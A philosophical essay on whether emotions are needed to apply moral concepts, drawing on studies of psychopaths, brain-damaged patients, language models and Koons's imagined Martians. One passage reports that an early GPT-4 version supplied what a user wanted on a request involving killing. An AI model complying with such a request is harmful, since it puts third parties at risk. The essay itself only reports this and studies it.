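If this is right, an agent without emotions might know which acts are bad and still misapply some moral words, because whether a word applies can depend on severity. A teasing remark may be unkind without being bad enough to be cruel. An agent that always underestimated severity would call many cruel remarks merely unkind. It could correct for this by comparing its answers with other people's, but only if its error was roughly the same each time. The patients' errors varied. They agreed with other people about most acts and differed sharply about a few.

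Victor Kumar concludes that psychopaths have a partial capacity for moral judgement, a position between the view that they have moral concepts and the view that they lack them. He treats moral judgement as having several features that typically occur together. For instance, people who judge an act morally wrong usually regard it as serious and think it wrong whatever the authorities say. Psychopaths may show some of these features weakly or unreliably. Kumar's position fits the mixed results better than either of the simpler views. It also makes the question one of degree, so it matters which words a person misapplies and in which cases.

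### Learning with feelings and judging without them

All the people in these studies had some emotions. Psychopaths can be bored, angry or excited, and the patients with brain damage had lost only some of their emotional responses. Nobody has found a person who can discuss right and wrong but to whom nothing matters. We can therefore only compare people who feel more with people who feel less, and have to guess whether the trend would continue down to no feeling. People might judge almost as well with much less emotion, even if they need some emotion to judge at all.

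These people also learned moral words from parents and teachers who had the usual feelings. Someone who suffers brain damage as an adult may rely on habits of judgement formed while they still felt guilt and pity. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Their intelligence was normal in most respects, but their moral reasoning was poor, unlike that of people who suffer similar damage later in life. This might mean that children need certain feelings to learn moral concepts, even if adults can keep using those concepts without the feelings. But the study covered only two people, and early damage to this region could disrupt learning for reasons that have little to do with emotion.

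If children do need such feelings, the reason may be that the feelings keep them listening to correction. A child who feels no guilt may learn little from being scolded, because the scolding does not bother him and he stops listening. A purely cognitive agent might avoid this problem by paying close attention to every correction without being bothered, although it would need some other reason to pay attention.

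The tests are not very good at showing whether someone follows a concept. People agree on the answers to questions about stealing and breaking promises, but almost everyone has heard those answers before. The footbridge case may be new to a prisoner, but people disagree about it, so his answer cannot show whether he has understood "wrong". A better test would use unfamiliar cases on which thoughtful people largely agree, such as the neighbour's letters, and would change one detail at a time. The stories about accidents and failed attempts come closest, but they vary only intention and outcome, and a learner could handle them with a simple rule.

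## Language models as a test case

Because nobody has found a person without any emotions, some philosophers have turned to large language models, computer systems trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. These models apply words such as "dishonest" and "unfair" to new cases, and many authors think the models have no feelings. If those authors are right, a language model is closer to a purely cognitive agent than Robert Harris was.

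### Fu's conversations with GPT-4

Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, argues that the language model GPT-4 could engage in moral cognition although it was "emotionless and agentless". Fu takes a definition of moral cognition from the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich. They say a mind must acquire norms, by noticing signs that a norm exists and working out what it requires. It must also put norms into effect, by storing them, recognizing when they apply, and being moved to comply or to make others comply.

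Fu then described the runaway trolley to ChatGPT, which named the problem and listed the theories that bear on it. Fu admits this might be mere association. In a less familiar case, a kindergarten teacher has one sweet and can give it either to one child or to five children in another room. A system that had only learned to recognize trolley problems might have counted the children, but ChatGPT gave advice about treating them all fairly. Fu also described an act of plagiarism as Fu's own. ChatGPT identified it as plagiarism, called it wrong, and advised withdrawing the paper and apologizing.

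A handful of conversations can show that a system sometimes gets such cases right, but not how often. Fu also assumes that moral cognition is a kind of information processing. Prinz, who thinks that emotions are part of moral judgements, would reject that assumption, but it doesn't matter here because following a concept only requires applying it correctly. Fu's evidence is weakest on motivation, since ChatGPT urged the user to comply with a norm but nothing showed that the norm motivated ChatGPT. Still, an amoralist can tell which acts are cruel without being motivated by moral norms.

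Fu thinks that GPT-4 needed human feedback as well as text to gain complete moral cognition. OpenAI published replies from an early version and from the released version, which the company had trained further using people's ratings of the model's answers. Given a request that involved killing, the early version acknowledged the violence but supplied what the user wanted, while the released version refused. But the early version could apparently recognize a wrong already, so the feedback may only have changed how the model responded.

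### Moral categories inside the models

Evidence from inside other models supports this second reading. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven "base" models, trained only to predict text, and seven versions of them that developers had trained further to follow instructions. They looked for five categories from a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

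When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers turns the sentence into a long list of numbers. Yu and colleagues collected about 200 short scenarios for each category and averaged the lists that they produced. For care, they then calculated

*v = (average for scenarios about care) − (average for other scenarios).*

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible lists, and a new text's distance along it serves as its score for care. The researchers scored Reddit posts that people had already sorted by category, without giving the models the labels. In all seven base models, the directions for all five categories separated the relevant posts from comparison texts. Further training changed these existing directions. For example, it made care more distinct in one model and all five categories less distinct in another.

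The separation was often modest. Yu and colleagues required a relevant post to outscore a comparison text more than 55 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50, and they measured each model at its best-performing layer. But when they added a multiple of *v* to the numbers inside a model, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion. This happened in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category.

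Finding *v* does not show that there is a natural pattern of the kind McDowell doubted anyone could find. *v* is a pattern in how a model processes descriptions, and the model learned from text full of words like "cruel" and "shameful". It may therefore have picked up an evaluative similarity, which McDowell never denied existed. The categories are also too broad to settle individual cases. For example, the neighbour's forged letters and the pitying friend's both fall under care, but only the neighbour's are cruel.

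### Harmless taboos

A harder test for an agent without emotions would use acts that people condemn based on little except their feelings. In a well-known example, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. Many people insist that this is wrong even when they cannot name anyone it harms, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports how three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, judged harmless taboo acts like this one.

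The models rated the acts as slightly less wrong than people do, and were less likely to support stopping them. As with people, their ratings of how wrong an act was correlated with their ratings of how much it would bother someone, but not with their ratings of how much harm it did.

If predicting these verdicts required feeling disgust, and the models feel none, the models should have failed. But a system can rate how bothersome an act is without being bothered by it. People who write about eating pets often express disgust and condemnation in the same sentence, so a system that learned from their writing could reproduce the connection. The acts are also a poor test of whether a model applies "wrong" correctly, because the family may have done nothing wrong. An agent that considered only harm would disagree with most people about the dog and might be right.

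In a second study, GPT-5 could both judge requests and carry them out. It always refused in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious purpose, but it often helped users commit the taboo acts even though it consistently condemned them. The paper treats this as a failure to act on moral judgement. That may be too harsh, since a waiter who thinks it wrong to eat veal can serve it without contradicting himself. In any case, a gap between judging and acting does not show that GPT-5 misunderstands "wrong".

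### When the person in the story has feelings

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested how models respond to emotions in the description of a case. They chose 4,678 everyday situations involving disputed norms from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote two further versions of each, one adding a pleasant emotion and the other an unpleasant one. In one example, a parent cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet, "feeling relief" or "feeling sadness". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

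Most models rated acts higher when the narrator felt a pleasant emotion, and most rated them lower when the emotion was unpleasant. The effect was largest in a small model, Qwen-3-8B, whose ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with pleasant emotions and fell by 1.15 with unpleasant ones. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24.

Saim and Jiang also used groups of nearly identical claims with agreed answers. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones in up to 20 per cent of the groups for the most affected model, and in 3 or 4 per cent for GPT-5.1.

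Four people rated 100 of the forum situations, and their average ratings rose slightly, by 0.20 with pleasant emotions and 0.25 with unpleasant ones. Saim and Jiang infer that humans do not share the models' bias. Four raters are too few to show that, especially since they disagreed. With unpleasant emotions, one rater's average fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85.

A change in the rating can also be correct. The neighbour enjoys writing the letters to the old man, and that enjoyment is much of what makes them cruel. A model that counted every mention of joy in an act's favour would rate the letters higher because of it. To apply "cruel" correctly, a model has to count joy against the neighbour but not against a nurse who enjoys cheering up her patients. The models made some distinctions like this. Remorse tended to raise their ratings although it is unpleasant, and relief tended to lower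 them, perhaps because relief suggests that the narrator knew something was wrong.

### Performance and competence

A system shows moral performance if it gives appropriate verdicts, and moral competence if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The atheist lawyer shows only performance if she has noticed only which pictures bring complaints. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares this with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to sums would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

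Competence matters for following a concept because a system that relies on an accidental feature can fail on new cases. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study of models that evidently relied on wording, since researchers reversed the models' ethical verdicts by rewording cases without changing anything morally relevant.

Most published tests would not reveal such a problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the opinions of volunteers or experts. In 66, the cases were fixed in advance, so newer models may have been trained on them. Almost all the evaluations used cases already edited to highlight the morally important facts. The survey found only one that gave a model raw information and required it to pick out what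 mattered.

Researchers can look for moral competence by checking whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarizes a 2024 study that compared the general values people and models endorse with their judgements about particular cases. People's values accounted for 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in their judgements, compared with 1 to 10 per cent for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both released in 2023. Those models could state a principle and judge a case, but researchers could predict very little about their judgements from their principles.

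Kilov and colleagues tested directly whether models can tell which facts matter morally. They gave twelve short cases from published collections to a group of lay people and six models (Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Both the people and the models had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without having to judge the cases themselves.

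The researchers used these comparisons to give each system a score, β, with the lay answers set at zero. The chance that a rater prefers a system's answer to a lay person's is 1/(1 + e^−β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out the relevant features, so raters would prefer its list about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks.

In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took twelve cases from an unpublished collection, so the cases could not have been in the models' training data. They used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded words that might have hinted at the answer, and the cases now included irrelevant facts. Three models did significantly worse than lay people at finding the important facts. Raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list about 41 per cent of the time, down from about 53 per cent in the first experiment. The figures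 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were about 45 and 47 per cent. All the models were still about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

This looks like the failure that Little, Nussbaum and Stocker would predict. If emotion makes morally important facts stand out, a system without emotions should struggle to notice them unprompted. But GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not do significantly worse than lay people, and there is no obvious reason to think that GPT-4o has feelings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lacks. So a lack of emotion cannot by itself explain why some of the models did badly.

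The experiment has other weaknesses. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had rewritten the cases. The researchers also chose the best human answer to each case from several, so the human standard was higher than an average person's. Professional philosophers scored no better than lay people, which might mean that they are no better at this or that the raters could not recognize a better answer. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about what later models can do.

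### What the training text contains

A newer model might pass every test of this kind, calling the neighbour's letters cruel, giving a less certain answer about the friend's, and explaining the difference. It would still have learned from novels, court reports, advice columns and family quarrels, in which people describe what others did to them and how they felt about it. Its training text would include the words of millions of people who have felt pity, even if the model never has.

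A language model's success at following moral concepts could mean that emotions are unnecessary for this, or that they are necessary but a learner can rely on other people's, much as people born blind learn about colour largely from the sighted. Yu and colleagues suggest that moral structure can emerge "from the statistical regularities of language alone". They may be right, but those regularities exist partly because of what people feel. Saim and Jiang make the same point about the bias they found, noting that the models learned from text written by people whose moral opinions are mixed with their emotions.

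Human feedback is another source of the same information. When a rater prefers a refusal to help a stalker, the rater's disgust or fear may influence the model even if nobody writes about it.

The choice between the two explanations matters more for some claims about emotion than for others. If a model with no emotions followed moral concepts by relying on ours, it would still refute the claim that an agent must have human emotions itself, which is all Koons needs. It would not refute the weaker claim that somebody must have the emotions and the learner needs a record of them. That claim is closer to McDowell, who asks the outsider to try to make sense of what the insiders admire. It also applies to children, who learn "cruel" from parents who wince and scold.

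But a model that only matched new cases to recorded reactions might fail on cases those reactions don't cover. A model trained only on text from before 1700, when few writers objected to baiting bears for entertainment, might repeat their indifference. Or it might start from their condemnation of tormenting a helpless person for fun, find no difference that justified treating the bear otherwise, and conclude that bear-baiting is cruel. Later reformers reached that conclusion, but they could feel sorry for the bear. A model that reached it would be going beyond the reactions in its text, though still starting from them.

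### States that work like emotions

The test also depends on whether the models lack emotions. Fu treats it as obvious that they do, but this is disputed, partly because "having an emotion" can mean different things. A model can label a paragraph as angry, and it can also represent internally that a character is angry. Saim and Jiang cite research that found information about sentiment inside Llama models. Neither labeling anger nor representing it amounts to being angry, since a novelist can keep track of a character's rage while staying calm.

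A state that worked like indignation would have to do more. It might keep the model's processing focused on the victim's injury, make the model less likely to help the culprit, and keep affecting its answers after the conversation changed topic. Saim and Jiang also mention a study in which models that could pay to punish unfairness gave more weight to emotion than to the cost. That is closer to what indignation does, though a model could make the same choices by imitating how indignant people behave.

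A functionalist would say that a state that did everything indignation does would be indignation. Others think that an emotion has to feel like something, or that it requires a body capable of reactions such as a faster pulse. If the functionalist is right and language models have such states, their success would be evidence that the emotions need not be human ones, rather than that an agent can do without emotions. So anyone who cites language models against the need for emotion has to show that they lack these states. Inferring that models have these states merely from their good moral verdicts would assume that such verdicts require emotion, which is the point in dispute.

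### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could train several models from scratch on different versions of the same text. One model would learn from all of it. For another, the researchers would remove every passage in which somebody reacts emotionally to what a person has done. They would keep ordinary verdicts such as "that was cruel", along with facts about what people want, believe, avoid and give up. For a third, they would remove the same amount of text at random, to control for the effect of having less to learn from. None would receive human feedback that favoured one moral answer over another.

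The researchers would then write 500 pairs of new cases on which thoughtful people largely agree. The cases in each pair would differ in one detail, as the neighbour's letters differ from the friend's in their motive. A model would score a point only if it judged both cases in a pair correctly, so tossing a coin for each case would earn about 125 points. Suppose the model trained with random text removed scores 430. If the model trained with emotional reactions removed scores 425, learners can manage with verdicts and plain facts. If it scores 250, they probably need some record of what people feel.

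A second stage would look for states that work like emotions. Using the method of Yu and colleagues, the researchers could find the directions inside the fully trained model that correspond to pity or indignation, and suppress them while the model judged the pairs. If the model could still describe what happened in each case but could no longer identify which acts were cruel, it had been using something connected with emotion to apply the word "cruel". That might still be only a representation of how people would feel. To find out, the researchers would have to check whether it also affected the model's behaviour as indignation affects ours.

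The design cannot remove every trace of feeling. People's emotions influenced which events they recorded and whether they called them cruel. Also removing judgments such as "that was cruel" would leave the model with no way to learn the word. The experiment could therefore show whether a learner needs reports of emotion, but not whether creatures who had never felt anything would have come up with the concept.

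### Semler on agents without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) asks whether something with no conscious experience could be a moral agent, that is, whether it could act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it did. This question is broader than whether it could follow moral concepts, but Semler's answer includes an argument about concepts.

Semler thinks a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand those reasons, and argues that none of this requires consciousness. People act on beliefs and desires without any particular feeling, as when a lecturer wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. An agent can tell from a report, or from signs in the nervous system, that someone is in pain, and count this as a reason to help. To understand why an act is wrong, it needs the reasoning abilities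 to follow an explanation, put it in its own words, and apply it to a similar case.

Pain seems to be the hardest case, since the concept is important to morality and most people know pain by feeling it. Semler grants that an agent that had never been in pain would lack part of the concept. But the agent could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behavior. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. We also rely on such knowledge when we judge that someone else is in pain, because we do not feel their pain.

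The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. According to Semler, he holds that nobody can use "morally wrong" correctly without understanding when certain emotions are appropriate, and that experiencing moral emotions gives us a grasp of wrongness we cannot get any other way. He compares an agent without such emotions to a blind person who identifies colours with a device. She can draw most of the conclusions sighted people draw, but he thinks she cannot grasp why a colour makes people calm or tired, because that depends on how it looks.

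Semler replies that Rodogno asks too much. A person can have the concept of red without being able to make every inference that sighted people make, and the blind person could learn which colours calm people and even why. This is a good reply if the missing inferences do not affect which things she calls red, but missing inferences might affect which things an agent calls wrong. An agent that could not work out that pity can humiliate a proud man would sometimes misjudge the people who pitied him. Rodogno would need to show that feeling is the only way to work this out, and Semler is right that nobody should simply assume it.

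Semler also appeals to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly as humans do but have no experiences. A zombie would use "wrong" just as we do, but partly because it had states that worked just like pity and indignation. The example therefore suggests that an agent could follow moral concepts without feeling anything, but it does not suggest that an agent could do so without states that function like emotions. A purely cognitive agent would lack both the feelings and these states.

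## Whether beings with other emotions would have another morality

An agent with no emotions might be unable to grasp human moral concepts, and so might a creature whose emotions are very unlike ours. On Koons's strong reading of McDowell's argument, such creatures can't tell which acts are cruel. Koons argues that even if this is right, cruelty could still be wrong for them.

He uses "incommensurability" for one group's inability to understand another's concepts. Rational incommensurability is a lack of common standards for settling disputes. A believer who appeals to a scripture and an atheist who rejects it may understand each other perfectly and still have no way to settle whether a certain act is a sin. Relativism is the stronger claim that a moral claim can be true for one group and not for another. To get from different emotions to relativism, one has to show that two groups that can't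 understand each other therefore lack common standards, and that without common standards there is no single right answer.

### Acts that drive Martians to their deaths

Koons imagines Martians whose emotions differ from ours and who have an especially important moral concept, Φ. Now and then a human does something Φ, and all the Martians nearby run away screaming and kill themselves. Humans can't see anything the Φ acts have in common. One might be whistling on a staircase and another folding a napkin in three, and no human can predict the next one.

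If people had no obligations involving concepts they could not grasp, a man could answer a Martian's warning about his whistling with "So what?" and keep whistling. Koons thinks we would clearly judge such a man morally bad. The man ought to defer to those who can apply the concept, so he should stop whistling.

That verdict is right, but it doesn't show that Φ itself has any authority over humans. The man knows that Martians will die, and by human morality it is already wrong to cause deaths he could easily prevent. A host can likewise see why he should keep peanuts away from an allergic guest without knowing any immunology. A relativist can accept all of this. Suppose instead that the Martians stay calm and healthy, and just remark that whistling on stairs is Φ and therefore wrong. Politeness might be a reason not to whistle in front of them, but it is much less clear that a man who whistles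 on his own stairs does anything wrong.

Deferring to others is also a poor substitute for following a concept oneself. Koons notes that a human who lacks the Martian concept Φ could avoid acts that Martians would call Φ, but could not avoid them because they were Φ. She can't apply the concept to a new case unless a Martian tells her the answer. Similarly, an agent that could not grasp "cruel" might behave well among people if it always asked them first and they answered honestly.

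### A duty to kill one's mother

In Koons's second case, deferring is not an option. A Martian tells a man that he is obliged to kill his mother. The man refuses because it would be cruel. The Martian replies that it has never understood the human concept of cruelty, but that killing her would certainly be Ψ, another Martian moral concept that humans can't understand. Since neither side understands the other's concept, they can't debate which of the two correctly applies.

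Koons thinks the man and the Martian can still argue about what the man ought to do. The man can say that his mother doesn't want to die, and that when people want something very much, others have at least some reason to let them have it. He can accept the Martian's word that the killing would be Ψ and ask why that is a good enough reason to do it. He can even argue that the Martians should give up the concept because it requires people to kill their mothers. Koons compares this with the feminist argument that we should stop using the word "chaste" because it implies a moral code that many feminists reject. But those feminists understand "chaste" very well, while the man knows only one thing that Ψ requires. That may be enough for him to object, but it gives him little to say if the Martian asks what should replace Ψ.

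Koons argues that even if Ψ isn't a moral concept, the man and the Martian have a real disagreement, because the man still has to decide whether to kill his mother. "Ought" has a general sense that concerns what to do given all the reasons, whatever kind they are. Someone planning a drug trial, for example, has to consider what the trial could establish, whether it would be ethical and whether anyone might sue. Two people can disagree about whether religious reasons count as well and still mean the same thing by "ought". The man and the Martian can disagree in the same way, even if they never settle the matter.

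Koons lists the ways in which their argument could end:

1. One side convinces the other.
2. Neither side is convinced, there is a fact about what the man ought to do, and the Martians are wrong but justified in their belief.
3. Neither side is convinced, there is such a fact, and the Martians are wrong and unjustified.
4. Neither side is convinced, and there is no fact that holds for both.

Only the last of these is relativism. If the Martians are merely stubborn, they are like members of the Flat Earth Society, whose obstinacy is no evidence about the shape of the Earth. Creatures can also be justified in believing something false. Koons imagines Venusians whose minds can handle only Euclidean geometry, in which parallel lines never meet. They have good reason to believe that space is Euclidean, but according to Einstein it is curved. It does not follow that the truth about geometry differs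 from one kind of creature to another.

Koons supposes, for the sake of the example, that the humans are right. A Martian could draw up the same list with the humans in the Venusians' place. There could still be a fact about what the man ought to do, but both sides would be left wondering which of them had missed it.

### What some creatures cannot find out

Koons's main point is that something can be true even if some creatures can't know it. Nobody will ever learn whether the universe contains an odd or an even number of neutrinos, but it presumably contains one or the other. His closest parallel to the Martians is the race of blind echo-locators who can't tell that a woman is blushing. Seeing the blush requires a special faculty, just as following Ψ may require a special emotion, but she is blushing whether or not they ever accept it.

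This is a good reply to anyone who infers relativism directly from a failure to agree. That inference needs another premise, perhaps that a claim can be true only for those who can check it, which few philosophers now accept. But the comparison doesn't show that there is a fact about the mother that both sides should recognize. The echo-locators could hold a sensitive thermometer to the woman's cheek, because blushing brings warm blood to the skin. The Venusians could in principle measure a very large triangle and find that its angles don't add up to 180 degrees. It is hard to think of a similar check, independent of human or Martian moral reactions, on whether killing the mother is wrong.

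Koons also suggests that the dispute might not last. Humans might one day know Martian culture well enough to understand all its concepts, or a third race that understood both sets of concepts might act as judge. Either could settle a dispute that came only from ignorance. But the judge might find that killing the mother would be both cruel and Ψ, and she would then have to decide which mattered more. If her own emotions guided that decision, a fourth race with different emotions might decide the other way.

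### Davidson's doubt about alien concepts

Perhaps we should not have granted that creatures could have moral concepts we can't grasp. Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own. A conceptual scheme is roughly a system of categories that organizes experience. Davidson links schemes to languages. If we can translate between two languages, their speakers can share a scheme, so a wholly alien scheme would require a language that we could not translate at all.

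Davidson then asks how we could tell that it was a language. Speaking involves many precise beliefs and intentions, and we probably couldn't attribute these to a creature without translating what it said. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us he is translating Plutonian, which we can't translate. Davidson thinks we would then have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

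Davidson also considers languages that we can translate only in part. An interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. In his example, a friend sees a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misidentified the boat, or he may use "yawl" differently from most people. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently.

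An interpreter who knows nothing of a language faces this problem with every sentence, and can start only by assuming that the speakers are mostly right. If Martians utter a sentence when and only when the sun is shining, she takes it to mean that the sun is shining. Davidson calls this policy charity, and thinks interpretation could never begin without it. An interpreter who follows it will always find a great deal of agreement. When some disagreement remains, he says, no general principle can force us to attribute it to people's concepts rather than their beliefs.

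Koons's Martians are not a counterexample to this. They issue warnings and talk about mothers and obligations, so humans must already have translated most of their language. Davidson allows translation to fail in places when most of it succeeds. He could add that the humans may have given up on translating Ψ too soon. Perhaps an act is Ψ if it gives the dead what they want, and the Martians believe that the man's dead father is lonely. The man would then understand the Martian but think it mistaken about the dead.

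Koons doubts that Davidson's argument rules out incommensurability altogether. He thinks humans might lack some concept that is as basic to another race as "left" and "right" are to us. We could not be aware of lacking it, but he thinks it would be a mistake to infer that this is impossible.

### Whether understanding requires moral agreement

In *Natural Reasons* (1989), the philosopher Susan Hurley applied Davidson's argument to ethics. In Sreenivasan's reconstruction, which Koons follows, an interpreter matches the aliens' moral sentences with moral sentences she believes. Suppose she translates one of theirs as "It is wrong to torment a prisoner." Whatever supports her sentence, such as the prisoner's pain and helplessness, must also support theirs. So she and the aliens both accept certain considerations as justifying a moral outlook. If that is always so, people who understand one another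 always share some standards, and rational incommensurability is impossible.

Sreenivasan and Koons reply that understanding doesn't always work by matching sentences in this way. The outsider who learns "plonk" matches sentences that the proud tribe accepts with sentences that she rejects. Koons adds that fluent speakers of German understand "gemütlich" without translating it into English. He also imagines the tribe defending its claim to superiority by saying the gods chose it, which no evidence could disprove. The outsider understands this defence but finds it worthless, and she and the tribe may have no shared way to settle the matter.

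This is a stronger reply to Hurley than to Davidson. Davidson requires agreement only on most things and leaves room for errors that an interpreter can explain. To learn "plonk", the outsider has to agree with the tribe about who is a stranger and who has bowed to whom. Even with that agreement, the tribe could be wrong every time it calls somebody plonk. But the agreement would not settle a dispute about whether strangers count for less than members of the tribe, and Hurley's argument was supposed to show that people who understand one another can always settle such disputes.

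Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, reaches a similar conclusion without challenging Davidson's theory of interpretation. Davidson thought that people who had the non-evaluative facts right and fully understood one another would agree on their basic values. Lillehammer thinks this is most plausible for values that any thinker must have, such as consistency. Davidson treated questions of fairness and justice as remote from these. As Lillehammer points out, communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice. Sometimes the standards for applying a moral word are themselves evaluative. For instance, whether it is right to compliment a man may depend on whether it will do him good, and people who know all the other facts can disagree about that.

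Lillehammer also quotes a passage in which Hurley limits her own claim. She says that the values we must share with others make problems intelligible in moral terms but don't supply solutions when fundamental values conflict. On this view, the Martian might have to see that the mother's wish to live counts for something, but could still think that Ψ counts for more.

Register (2006), in *Donald Davidson and Moral Realism*, argues that Davidson's general arguments against scepticism and relativism should also apply to moral beliefs, because moral beliefs get their content in the same way as other beliefs, partly from the world and partly from their connections with one another. According to *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, however, Ludwig seems to think that Davidson was simply confused when he applied them to normative beliefs. Even if Register is right and any community's coherent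 moral beliefs must be mostly true, the belief that the man should kill his mother could still be false.

### If emotions help to make acts wrong

So far, emotions have been treated as ways of detecting moral facts. The strongest argument for relativism relies instead on response-dependent theories, which hold that an act is wrong because of what it would make suitable judges feel. Suppose that the killing would horrify any well-informed human and delight any well-informed Martian. If humans are the suitable judges for humans and Martians for Martians, the killing is wrong for humans and right for Martians. Unlike the echo-locators, the Martians have not failed to notice any fact. The disagreement is more like one between a person who enjoys pistachio ice cream and a person who dislikes it, since neither is mistaken.

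In his 2003 paper, Koons accepts that theories of this kind lead to relativism and treats that as a reason to reject them. Their defenders usually try to avoid relativism by tying morality to the feelings that people actually have. Koons quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined people disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". On the revised theory, those things would still be worthless, because we, as we actually are, don't value them. Lewis thought this revision hid the worry without removing it. The revision helps even less with Martians. If they exist, their feelings are as actual as ours, and a Martian who speaks of what "we" actually value means Martians. The revised theory would give each race a fixed standard, and the two standards would conflict.

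Even full knowledge and a vivid imagination might not bring everyone's feelings into agreement, because people's moral commitments have already shaped their feelings. A supporter of animal rights and a contented meat-eater could learn everything there is to know about painless slaughter and still react differently. Koons calls a defender's hope that everyone would agree under these ideal conditions "the myth of the innocent disposition". The defender can't require people to start with the correct commitments, because the theory was supposed to explain which commitments are correct. Koons thinks that people with no commitments would have reactions too crude to settle most moral questions.

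A relativist can welcome this argument, since it gives another reason to expect humans and Martians to disagree. It counts against the theory only if morality is objective. Koons makes the ordinary assumption that if one person says an act is right and another says it isn't, at most one of them is correct. People do argue as if this were true, but they have only argued with other humans. They also used to assume that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, and physicists now think this depends on how the observer is moving. A relativist could say that the assumption about "right" is similar, and that it works among humans because their feelings are so alike.

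McDowell's own version, on which wrong acts merit a response, is harder to turn into relativism, because the killing could merit horror from everyone even if no Martian could feel it. Koons agrees that this version leads to relativism only if the two races' reasons have no common measure, and perhaps not even then.

Koons's alternative gives feeling a smaller role. He thinks a moral practice can begin and continue only among creatures with some benevolence. Once they care about one another's welfare, they can work out rules against cruelty by reasoning about what would serve their well-being or freedom. Their benevolence explains why they have a morality, but it doesn't make particular moral claims true. He suspects that every race with a language is benevolent, because language requires cooperation. If so, the Martian may be more responsive to the man's plea for his mother than it seemed.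 But creatures can cooperate while caring only about those they cooperate with, so Martians might be devoted to one another and not care about the welfare of humans.

Even if all rational creatures were benevolent, they might develop different rules. According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, it is plausible that rational Martians with different emotions would not share human moral norms. This is a claim about which norms Martians would accept, so it could be true whether or not those norms were correct.

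Differences in feeling can also change what people owe one another without making morality relative. Koons points out that teasing a thick-skinned person enjoys would be cruel to someone more sensitive. The rule against cruelty is the same in both cases, but it requires different behaviour because the two people feel differently. For the same reason, the man who whistles on the stairs should stop if it would drive Martians to their deaths. But the rule also requires him to spare his mother, because whether killing her would be cruel depends most on her feelings. A Martian that rejects the rule would have to explain why its own feelings, or those of other Martians, should decide what happens to her.
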